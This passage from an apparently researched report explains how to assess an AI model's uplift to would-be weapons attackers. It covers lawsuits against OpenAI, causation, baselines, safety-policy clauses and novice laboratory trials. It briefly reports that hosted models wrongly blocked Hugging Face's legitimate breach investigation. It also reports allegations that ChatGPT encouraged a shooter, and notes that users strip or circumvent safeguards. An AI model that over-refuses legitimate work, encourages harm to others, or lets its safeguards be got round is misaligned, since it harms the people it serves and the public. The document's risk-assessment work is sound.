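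In most respects, M's developer is more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. It sells access on the same terms to everyone and knows only that some customers will misuse it. But M does more than carry a user's messages. One reason the Twitter claim failed was that the companies had not advised ISIS, whereas M answers a request for help with advice written for that user. A plaintiff would have difficulty proving knowledge. A court would probably look for a person at the company who knew what the user intended, and no employee reads most conversations. That changes if staff review a suspicious account and leave it open. The developer of an open-weight model may never see the requests.

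An assessor should not read too much into either decision. Both apply particular federal statutes, and a company that is not an accomplice may still be negligent under state law. They also leave open how much the defendants' products helped. In the Twitter case, the Court criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS, because the issue was whether the companies had culpably joined in the attack. The assessor's concern is closer to the lower court's, since he needs to know how valuable M would be to an attacker. He should use a separate field to record what the developer knew.

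### Suits by people whom a chatbot's user injured

Victims' families have begun bringing such claims against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. None of the attacks described here involved a biological or chemical weapon, but each killed someone other than the user.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The family of one of the dead alleges in a lawsuit that the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot helped him plan and encouraged his delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged harm. In October 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for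 the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

OpenAI's reply about public information is a but-for argument with the internet as the baseline. If the accused could easily have found the same facts elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference to what he could do. The reply is weaker if the chatbot saved him effort by selecting the facts and fitting them to his plans. It also does not answer the allegation of encouragement, because a web page cannot respond to someone's delusions over thousands of messages. Uplift as defined here measures ability, so an assessor who relied on it alone would miss a model's effect on a person's willingness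 to attack.

The largest group of suits concerns Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025. It told CBS News that it had considered alerting the police but had seen no credible risk of serious physical harm (*OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*). The plaintiffs allege that staff recommended contacting the police and that the company refused. By November there were 41 suits, including one from the provincial government (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss them. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that it had no duty to warn. It also points out that none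 of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with limited redactions covering advice on making explosives or other weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She had not decided whether OpenAI was liable. A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia was due on 17 December.

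The claim about warning the police does not depend on uplift. OpenAI could have had a duty to report the shooter even if the shooter learned nothing from ChatGPT, and a model could give a large uplift to someone whose messages never looked suspicious. The plaintiffs base this duty on the *Tarasoff* rule, from a 1970s California case about a psychotherapist whose patient killed a woman. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, therapists must take reasonable care to protect "reasonably identifiable victims" from a dangerous patient, and 29 states now have some mandatory duty of this kind. OpenAI replies that it is not a therapist. The rule is also harder to apply to biological weapons because nobody could identify the victims of a pandemic in advance, although the developer could still call the police.

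A register should separate harm to users from harm to others, because a safeguard that protects a user from himself may do nothing for the people he wants to hurt. Both kinds of harm occurred in Connecticut in August 2025, when Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in a California state court and his in a federal one. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, reasoning that whether ChatGPT had encouraged harm to a third party was not necessarily the same issue as whether it had encouraged self-harm (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

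### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

Moral philosophers have more specific terms for the locksmith's help. In a 1967 essay on abortion and the doctrine of double effect, Philippa Foot distinguished two ways of allowing harm. A person may fail to stop a sequence already under way, or may remove an obstacle holding it back, which she described as roughly equivalent to enabling. In the burglary, the pupil does the harm, a neighbour who sees him at the door and goes back to bed allows it, and the locksmith enables it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), treat enabling as a category of its own. In a 2014 study with Matthew Lindauer, they found that ordinary people also distinguish enabling from doing and allowing harm when they judge who owes compensation.

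M's main role in a biological attack would be to enable it, by supplying knowledge that the novice lacks. Enabling harm usually seems less grave than doing it because another person decides that the harm should happen. If people had to avoid every action that a criminal could exploit, the people with the worst intentions would determine what everyone else was free to do, and locksmiths could not teach their trade or chemists publish their research.

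These reasons are much weaker when the enabler knows what will happen. Suppose a pupil tells the locksmith which house he plans to rob and asks for a lesson on its lock. If the locksmith refuses, he loses one fee and can still teach everyone else. Blame is not a fixed amount that the two divide, so the burglar's guilt doesn't reduce the locksmith's, just as a robber's guilt doesn't make his getaway driver innocent.

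A developer is rarely in that position. It may know that a few users among millions will ask for help with weapons without knowing which ones. Shopkeepers who sell kitchen knives also know that a few customers may misuse them, and few people think their shops should close. But a knife attack usually injures a few people, whereas a pandemic could kill millions, so developers have reason to take precautions that would be excessive for a knife shop. The drawbacks of those precautions also matter, and legitimate users bear some of them. A developer that leaves out a safeguard it knows to be effective and to have few drawbacks is harder to excuse than one that has no such safeguard available.

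Some philosophers would place M closer to doing harm. In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), Fiona Woollard argues that the moral status of removing a barrier depends partly on whose barrier it is. A man who stops holding a door shut allows what comes through it, but a man who takes away his neighbour's doorstop does more than allow it. The difficulty of making a weapon is a barrier that protects everybody, and M's developer does not provide it, so lowering it looks more like removing the neighbour's doorstop. The comparison is loose, because M's help leads to harm only if another person decides to cause it.

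The assessor does not need to settle this dispute. He can use "enable" in the entry because it accurately describes the role of M's answers, but he should not reduce the risk estimate on the grounds that enabling is a lesser wrong than doing, since the same number of people would die whichever term applies. The cyber entry may need a different verb because M could carry out much of an intrusion itself.

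### When two models could each have helped

The but-for test has a well-known weakness that is serious for weapons uplift. Suppose a rival company's model, N, is as capable as M. The novice is stuck on one problem, asks both models, gets the same correct answer from each and goes on to attack. If either model had been unavailable, he would have used the other's answer, so under the but-for test neither model caused the attack, even though he would have failed if both had been unavailable.

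Lawyers call this overdetermination. American courts faced it in the early twentieth century, in cases where two fires merged and destroyed a property that either fire alone would have destroyed. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's highest court accepted that a railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The third *Restatement* now treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each would have been sufficient on its own. The word "substantial" is of little help to an assessor, though, because it doesn't specify how much assistance would count.

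The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985, building on Hart and Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result. One such set contains M's answer and the novice's intention, materials and work, but not N's answer. This set is sufficient for the attack but would not be without M's answer, so M is a cause. By the same reasoning, N is also a cause.

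If the novice asks only M, but would have gone to N had M refused, M again makes no difference under the but-for test. Under Wright's test, M is a cause and N is not, because N never gave an answer that could be among the actual conditions. That seems right, and an incident report written after an attack should likewise record that M supplied the help and that N could have. The test is less useful before an attack, when there are no actual conditions to put in the set. It also doesn't measure how much M contributed.

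A register is mostly about the future, so the assessor may do better to ask whether M raises the probability of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the novice cannot succeed without a correct answer, and that M and N each give a correct answer half the time, independently. The figures below are his chances of getting at least one correct answer.

| Models available | Chance of a correct answer |
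|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| M only | 50% |
| N only | 50% |
| Both | 75% |

M adds 50 percentage points if N does not exist and 25 if it does. Its contribution falls to zero only if N succeeds whenever M does. "He could have used another model" is therefore a weaker excuse than it sounds, unless someone has tested whether the other model fails on the same questions. If both models learned from similar data and fail on most of the same questions, M's true contribution could be well below 25 points.

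The probability test has its own weakness, because its result depends on whether the comparison includes N. If both models were perfectly reliable, M would add 100 percentage points if N were left out and nothing if N were included. Both figures would be correct, so the assessor would have to state which one he had used. Choosing a baseline therefore includes deciding how to treat competitors' models and a company's own earlier releases.

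Whatever the baseline, the assessor can also record a second figure for the combined contribution of all comparable models, including M and N. Otherwise, if M's developer enters zero because N exists, and N's developer enters zero because M exists, neither register shows that novices have become far more capable than they were before either model. Derek Parfit made a related argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. The combined figure should not be added to M's own figure, and it would be more useful to a government than to M's developer, which cannot withdraw N.

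### Recording the risk without settling blame

An assessor can describe M's possible contribution without deciding whether the developer would deserve blame. For the biological entry he could write: "M may enable a malicious user without laboratory training to solve problems that would otherwise stop him. Comparable models may offer the same help." If the evidence changes, he can revise the estimate without reopening an argument about fault. The register's "owner" field names the person who must manage the risk, even if that person had no part in creating it, so it does not assign fault either.

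One objection is that this neutrality favours the company. A heading such as "misuse" already directs attention to the user, and a register that leaves out fault may make it easier for a developer to regard attacks as somebody else's doing. The assessor can answer much of this objection by recording facts that bear on blame, including what the developer knew about M's capabilities, which safeguards it had available and why it rejected any of them. Those facts will inform readers' own judgement better than a word like "culpable" would.

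Those facts could be awkward in court, because an entry that predicts weapons misuse is evidence that the developer foresaw it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the event is not enough by itself to govern advanced AI, and is in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate those risks properly. Until such checks exist, a company's lawyers may prefer a vague entry. That would be worse for the people the register is meant to protect, because the staff responsible for M's safeguards need to know exactly what help they are trying to prevent.

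## Choosing a baseline for marginal risk

The choice of baseline for M's biological entry can change the result more than M's performance in testing. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a harmless practice task with M's help. The table gives invented results for similar groups that had other help, and M's uplift, U, over each group.

| What the comparison group had | Successes out of 100 | M's uplift (U) |
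|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 8 | 3.75 |
| Web search and books today | 10 | 3 |
| A rival's public model | 24 | 1.25 |
| An open-weight model without safeguards | 27 | 1.1 |
| An expert's help | 60 | 0.5 |

M is the same in every row. If the entry listed M's uplift only as "low", the rating could be based on any of the last three comparisons, and a reader who doubted it wouldn't know which one to check.

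Companies already publish ratings that depend on this choice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as having a "Limited" effect on biological weapons risk. On a 200-question test of routine molecular biology, Beam picked exactly the right set of answers 48.5% of the time. SecureBio reports that a score of 33% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. But Beam ranked eighth among the 13 open-weight models tested, almost 11 points behind the leader, Kimi K3.

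The rating is consistent with both results because "Limited" means that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Someone who saw the word without its definition might conclude that Beam knows little biology. The test covers general laboratory knowledge, and Reflection AI notes that the test cannot show whether a model would help anyone do harm.

### The six steps of a marginal risk analysis

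Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for making such comparisons explicit. Researchers at the time were reaching opposite conclusions about the same danger. Some pointed out that open-weight models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and others replied that the information was already on the internet. The method adapts threat modelling from computer security and has six steps:

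1. *Threat identification*: the analyst names the misuse, the way an attacker would carry it out, and the attacker's likely resources. A lone novice and a state laboratory need separate analyses.
2. *Existing risk*: the analyst describes how much of this danger society already faces without open-weight models.
3. *Existing defences*: the analyst describes the technical and legal protections already in place and how well they work. An email filter, for example, may stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.
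4. *Evidence of marginal risk*: the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds something that the existing risk does not include and the existing defences would not stop.
5. *Ease of defending against new risk*: the analyst considers how defences could improve in response, including with the help of AI.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions*: the analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt.

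The analyst establishes the baseline in steps 2 and 3, before looking at what the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either the world as it is or a hypothetical, such as the same model released as a hosted service. If the baseline is a hosted service, the analyst has to examine how well its safeguards work, because users can get around those too.

Although the method was designed for open-weight models, an assessor can use it for M. The method does not determine whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot cover unforeseen dangers, and does not make companies coordinate.

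Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues (2023), clearly described the threat that people without training might obtain and create pandemic pathogens. It covered existing defences only in part and left out controls on buying raw materials. Kapoor and colleagues found the other four steps missing, including any comparison with what the internet already offered. They also cited two early experiments in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information.

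For cybersecurity, Kapoor and colleagues examined a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues that discussed harmful software in broad terms, without identifying particular attackers or giving evidence that open-weight models had contributed to an incident. Kapoor's group then analyzed a narrower danger, the automated discovery of software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. A hosted model would not necessarily be safer, because its developer would struggle to distinguish a criminal's request from a security researcher's. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found the same flaw in a piece of code.

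The method can also reveal considerable marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found this for sexual deepfakes, because people could adapt open-weight models to depict particular individuals and defences were weak. They also stressed that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. Gopal and colleagues had not shown that open-weight models added biological risk, but nobody had ruled this out.

### What has changed since 2024

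These findings date from February 2024, so an assessor should not assume they still hold. In July 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open-weight models, as required by a presidential order. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting these models, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act as their capabilities grew. The report therefore gives little support to the claim that open-weight models now add no risk.

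Model capabilities grew. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of the company's leading hosted models, on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models on this test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

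Guerra's team at RAND found a similarly small gap in 2026. This is strong evidence that a capable alternative to M exists, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks that alternative would make possible. Guerra says the risk is very hard to test from start to finish, so her team relies on "snapshots" of where a model might help.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, draw a firmer conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the difficulty of learning laboratory skills, creating a false sense of security. If they are right, the claim that information alone was never the main obstacle is less reassuring than it seemed in 2024.

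The low estimate for cybersecurity depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Attackers have since used models to do most of the work of an intrusion. Defenders sometimes have worse access than the 2024 analysis assumed, because safeguards can block them too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigated a break-in on its servers. Leading hosted models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A new analysis would have to include both changes, which have opposite effects on the estimate.

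Biological defences are also incomplete. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against AI-enabled attacks and describes today's safeguards as fragmented across companies and countries. Some of the nine measures will take years to build. A user can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, so an assessor at step 5 should not count a planned defence as an existing one.

The comparison that Kapoor and colleagues found missing is still rare. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

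### Five possible baselines

Web search and books are the most natural comparison because people had them before they had chatbots. Information that a model repeats from a textbook available in any library should not count against the model. Researchers can reproduce this baseline by giving one group of volunteers a search engine and no model. However, assessors may wrongly assume that a novice would have found, understood and applied any fact that is public somewhere. If ten web pages disagree, a novice may not know which one is right, even if an expert might. The baseline is also becoming harder to reproduce because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and volunteers who read those answers are using a language model.

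Using a fixed past year as the baseline avoids that problem. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines its "High" level for biology partly by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google DeepMind does something similar without naming a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world "without generative AI" as the comparison.

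A fixed baseline lets an assessor compare results from different years. But the result includes everything that language models have learned to do since 2021, even if a free rival does it equally well, and is easy to mistake for M's own contribution. Nobody can fully recreate 2021, so the comparison group usually has today's tools without the AI. A company does not necessarily use one baseline throughout. Anterola and colleagues, for example, found no stated comparison in OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks.

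To find out what M's release would change, the assessor has to compare M with models that are already public. These models differ widely, though assessors usually make the mistake of treating them as interchangeable. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse biological requests that they should refuse. The best open-weight model scored 47.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%. Scores for hosted models could also change within weeks. When the researchers retested four of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28 percentage points higher and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 15 points lower. An entry that compares M with public models therefore needs to include their names and the date of the test.

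An open-weight model with its safeguards removed is often the most realistic alternative for a determined attacker, and its developer cannot withdraw it. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described tests of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety organisation. The model was only a few months behind leading hosted models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in the tests. However, GLM-5.2 refused some requests in BioTIER, where it scored 33.4%, so an assessor should not assume from one set of tests that a model answers everything.

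This baseline can make M look harmless by overstating what the novice could do without it. Someone with no laboratory training may be unable to run a very large model or remove its safeguards, although he could find somebody to do it for him. The comparison should also treat both models alike. If the assessor tests M with its safeguards on and the open-weight model with its safeguards off, the result will combine a difference in ability with a difference in how often the models refuse. Both differences matter, but M's safeguards may fail, so the assessor also needs to test M without them.

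Testing the alternative properly takes work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. They trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with open-weight and hosted models. Few developers seem to be this thorough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models and identifies only one whose evaluations met all four of the standards it proposes. M's assessor may therefore have to test the rival model himself.

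Expert human help is a useful upper reference point and a suitable baseline for an organised group that could recruit a specialist. It is usually the wrong baseline for a lone novice, because an expert might refuse to help, ask for money or call the police. M could be much worse than an expert and still be the best help the novice can get, and it could give the same help to thousands of people at once. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model that beats experts on a written test is as useful as having an expert in the laboratory.

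### How small steps add up

When each new model's baseline includes the models released before it, every release can look minor while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project starts at 1%, and ten successive releases each raise it by a tenth of its current value. After *n* releases the chance is

p = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

These numbers are invented, and the table gives the result at several points.

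| Releases so far | Chance of success | U over the previous release | U over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61% | 1.1 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 2.14% | 1.1 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 2.59% | 1.1 | 2.59 |

Each developer can truthfully report that its model added little. Yet if 1,000 people tried, about 26 would now succeed instead of 10. If every developer had to add safeguards at a U of 2, no model would reach that threshold when compared with the previous one, but the eighth release would cross it when compared with the original starting point.

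A trial could easily miss the individual steps as well. Researchers would need about 163,000 volunteers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 1,100 per group to detect the full rise from 1% to 2.59%. A finding of "no significant difference from existing models" may therefore mean only that the trial was too small to detect one.

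The ten releases build up risk only because each one improves on the last. A model that merely matches its predecessors adds nothing to the chance of success unless it is easier to get, cheaper or less likely to refuse. Beam, for example, was well behind the best open-weight models on the molecular biology test, so it does not seem to be an advance in that ability. gpt-oss is closer to the kind of release that builds up risk, because Wallace and colleagues found that it might slightly increase biological capability compared with other open-weight models. They also found that their specially trained version was less capable than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" level for biology. One such increase may be acceptable, but somebody needs to keep track of the total over a series of them.

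A developer controls only its own release. In the example, if the tenth developer held its model back, the chance of success would still be 2.36%. That is the right baseline for deciding how much holding back would improve safety, and a developer that ignored it might give up a useful model for a small gain. But because the figure already includes the effects of the first nine releases, it is not a suitable baseline for judging whether language models have made novices more dangerous.

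The comparison can also become outdated after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that users may get around a model's safeguards or weaken them with further training, and recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. The baseline can weaken too if a rival tightens the safeguards on its hosted model, which may make M the easiest source of help even though M hasn't changed.

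### Clauses about competitors

Some companies' safety policies let them take a rival's release into account. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

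Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its added contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 in February 2026, so an assessor should not cite the old clause as current policy. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, says that the company's measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, as Anterola and colleagues report. This does not by itself permit the company to weaken its measures.

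These documents change often enough that assessors should record the version and date of any clause they rely on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, still uses Anthropic's version 2.2. Anterola and colleagues used version 2 of OpenAI's framework in July 2026, but OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own section on when to accept a risk, so an assessor at OpenAI would need to check both.

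There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, and they may achieve very little if a malicious user can get the same help elsewhere in a few minutes. A careful developer could also lose its customers to a careless one, leaving more people on the less protected model. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a developer from its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption is particularly easy to defend because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

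The case is weaker for safeguards against misuse. Two companies could each cite the other's release as a reason to relax their safeguards, and neither could easily check what the other had done. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, others face pressure to match it. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but do not remove it. If the rival is an open-weight model without safeguards, almost any protection is "more protective". The condition about overall risk also depends on a baseline, so ten companies could each satisfy it while adding a small amount of risk.

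Competitor clauses need a limit that does not depend on competitors. For example, a developer could commit to minimum safeguards once its model gives a specified amount of uplift over tools without AI, whatever its rivals have released. It could still compare its model with rivals' models when choosing measures beyond that minimum.

### Recording two baselines

The assessor should record a fixed baseline and a current one side by side, and should never let one replace the other. The fixed baseline is a set of tools without generative AI, and it stays the same in every version of the entry. The current baseline is the best help that this particular malicious user could realistically get on the date of the entry if M were unavailable. With the invented results from the practice task, M's biological entry would look like this:

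| | Fixed baseline | Current baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Help without M | Tools available in 2021 | A named open-weight model without safeguards, tested on a stated date |
| Successes without M | 8 in 100 | 27 in 100 |
| Successes with M | 30 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| U | 3.75 | 1.1 |
| Main use | Deciding whether the capability calls for safeguards | Estimating what withholding M would achieve |

If the left figure is high and the right one is low, novices have become much more capable, but M's developer can do little about it alone. The assessor should keep the entry open and tell those who can act on the shared risk, such as government agencies or other developers. If both figures are high, M is adding a lot, and the developer has a strong reason to strengthen its safeguards or delay release. When updating the current baseline, the assessor should keep the earlier results with their dates,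 so that later readers can see whether small increases have added up to a large one.

The choice of 2021 is somewhat arbitrary, and another year before capable chatbots were available would also work. An assessor who has to change the fixed baseline should report results against both the old and new baselines for at least one release, as statisticians do when they change the base year of a price index.

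For M's cyber entry, the fixed baseline should include the skills and software that the criminal group had before it used language models, because it could already break into networks. The current baseline should also include open-weight models that can carry out parts of an intrusion themselves. If the assessor reused the novice baseline from the biological entry, he would record how much M helps a beginner, which could be far more or far less than it helps this group.

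## Measuring uplift in biology and chemistry

M's biological entry now has two baselines, but its success rates are still invented. Someone assessing a real model might have a transcript of it answering a dangerous question, its score on a virology test, and the results of an experiment with volunteers. Only the experiment compares people who have the model with people who don't, and few such experiments exist.

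### Three questions about misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence of this kind by whether it concerns plausibility, performance or observed use.

| Question | Usual evidence | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: can anyone use the system for this at all? | Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker; probing by other AI models | One transcript of a dangerous answer |
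| Performance: how well does it work? | Standard tests, experiments with people, comparisons with other methods | A virology score or an uplift trial |
| Observed use: do people use it this way? | Monitoring of accounts, investigations, incident databases | A report on a suspicious account |

Measuring uplift requires measuring a model's performance. A tester who gets one dangerous answer from a model has shown that misuse is plausible, but not that the answer would help anyone more than a web search. Failing to get such an answer doesn't prove that the model can't give one, because people often discover what a model can do only by trial and error. Goldstein and Sastry mention a paper in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's results. They suggest a safety margin in which testers can treat a harm as plausible if a model comes close to causing it, since further training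 or extra tools might make the model capable of it.

Evidence of observed use is scarce in biology because attacks are rare and attackers hide what they do. A biological entry therefore depends mainly on performance, which researchers can measure for the model alone or for a person using it.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers a model, withhold it from others and compare their results. They recruit people who resemble the user described in the entry, such as adults without laboratory training. They assign these people to groups at random because those who choose to use a chatbot may also be more persistent or better at science, and random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

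The control group's tools are the trial's baseline. Anthropic gives its control groups the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The researchers must then block AI-written answers in search results. Graders should not know which group produced the work they are grading.

Volunteers work on a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills to making a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) says the task should be safe even when people make mistakes, resemble what the attacker would do, and be so hard that few people in the control group finish it. If nearly everyone succeeds with the internet alone, the model can barely raise the success rate.

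A hard task creates a statistical problem, because a small trial will then see very few successes in either group. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In the invented cases below, the model always doubles the success rate, so U is 2 in every row.

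| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Even if none of the 50 volunteers in a trial succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 6%.

One remedy is to record how far each person gets, since partial progress is much more common than success. Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift trials will nearly always be too small for significance tests, and that researchers should focus on describing where people get stuck and how they use the model. Those descriptions would help a developer decide which answers to restrict, but an assessor still needs some estimate of how much the model helped.

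### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public trial of laboratory work ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

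The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August, and all ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, using safe stand-ins, on five tasks that together represent producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

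The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That gives a U of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts came to 12% without models and 27% with them. The control group's actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting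 a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had roughly a one in four chance of missing even a rise to about 17%.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. When growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This evidence suggests that some uplift is more likely than none,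 but the pooled analysis deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

It is hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than the participants. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to complete a project from start to finish. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and an attacker might have years instead of eight weeks.

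Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a routine three-day task whose product was harmless. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the trial does not show what either group could have done alone.

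Evidence of this quality takes a long time to produce. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. This approach suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, whose developers cannot tighten the safeguards after release.

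### Novices at a computer

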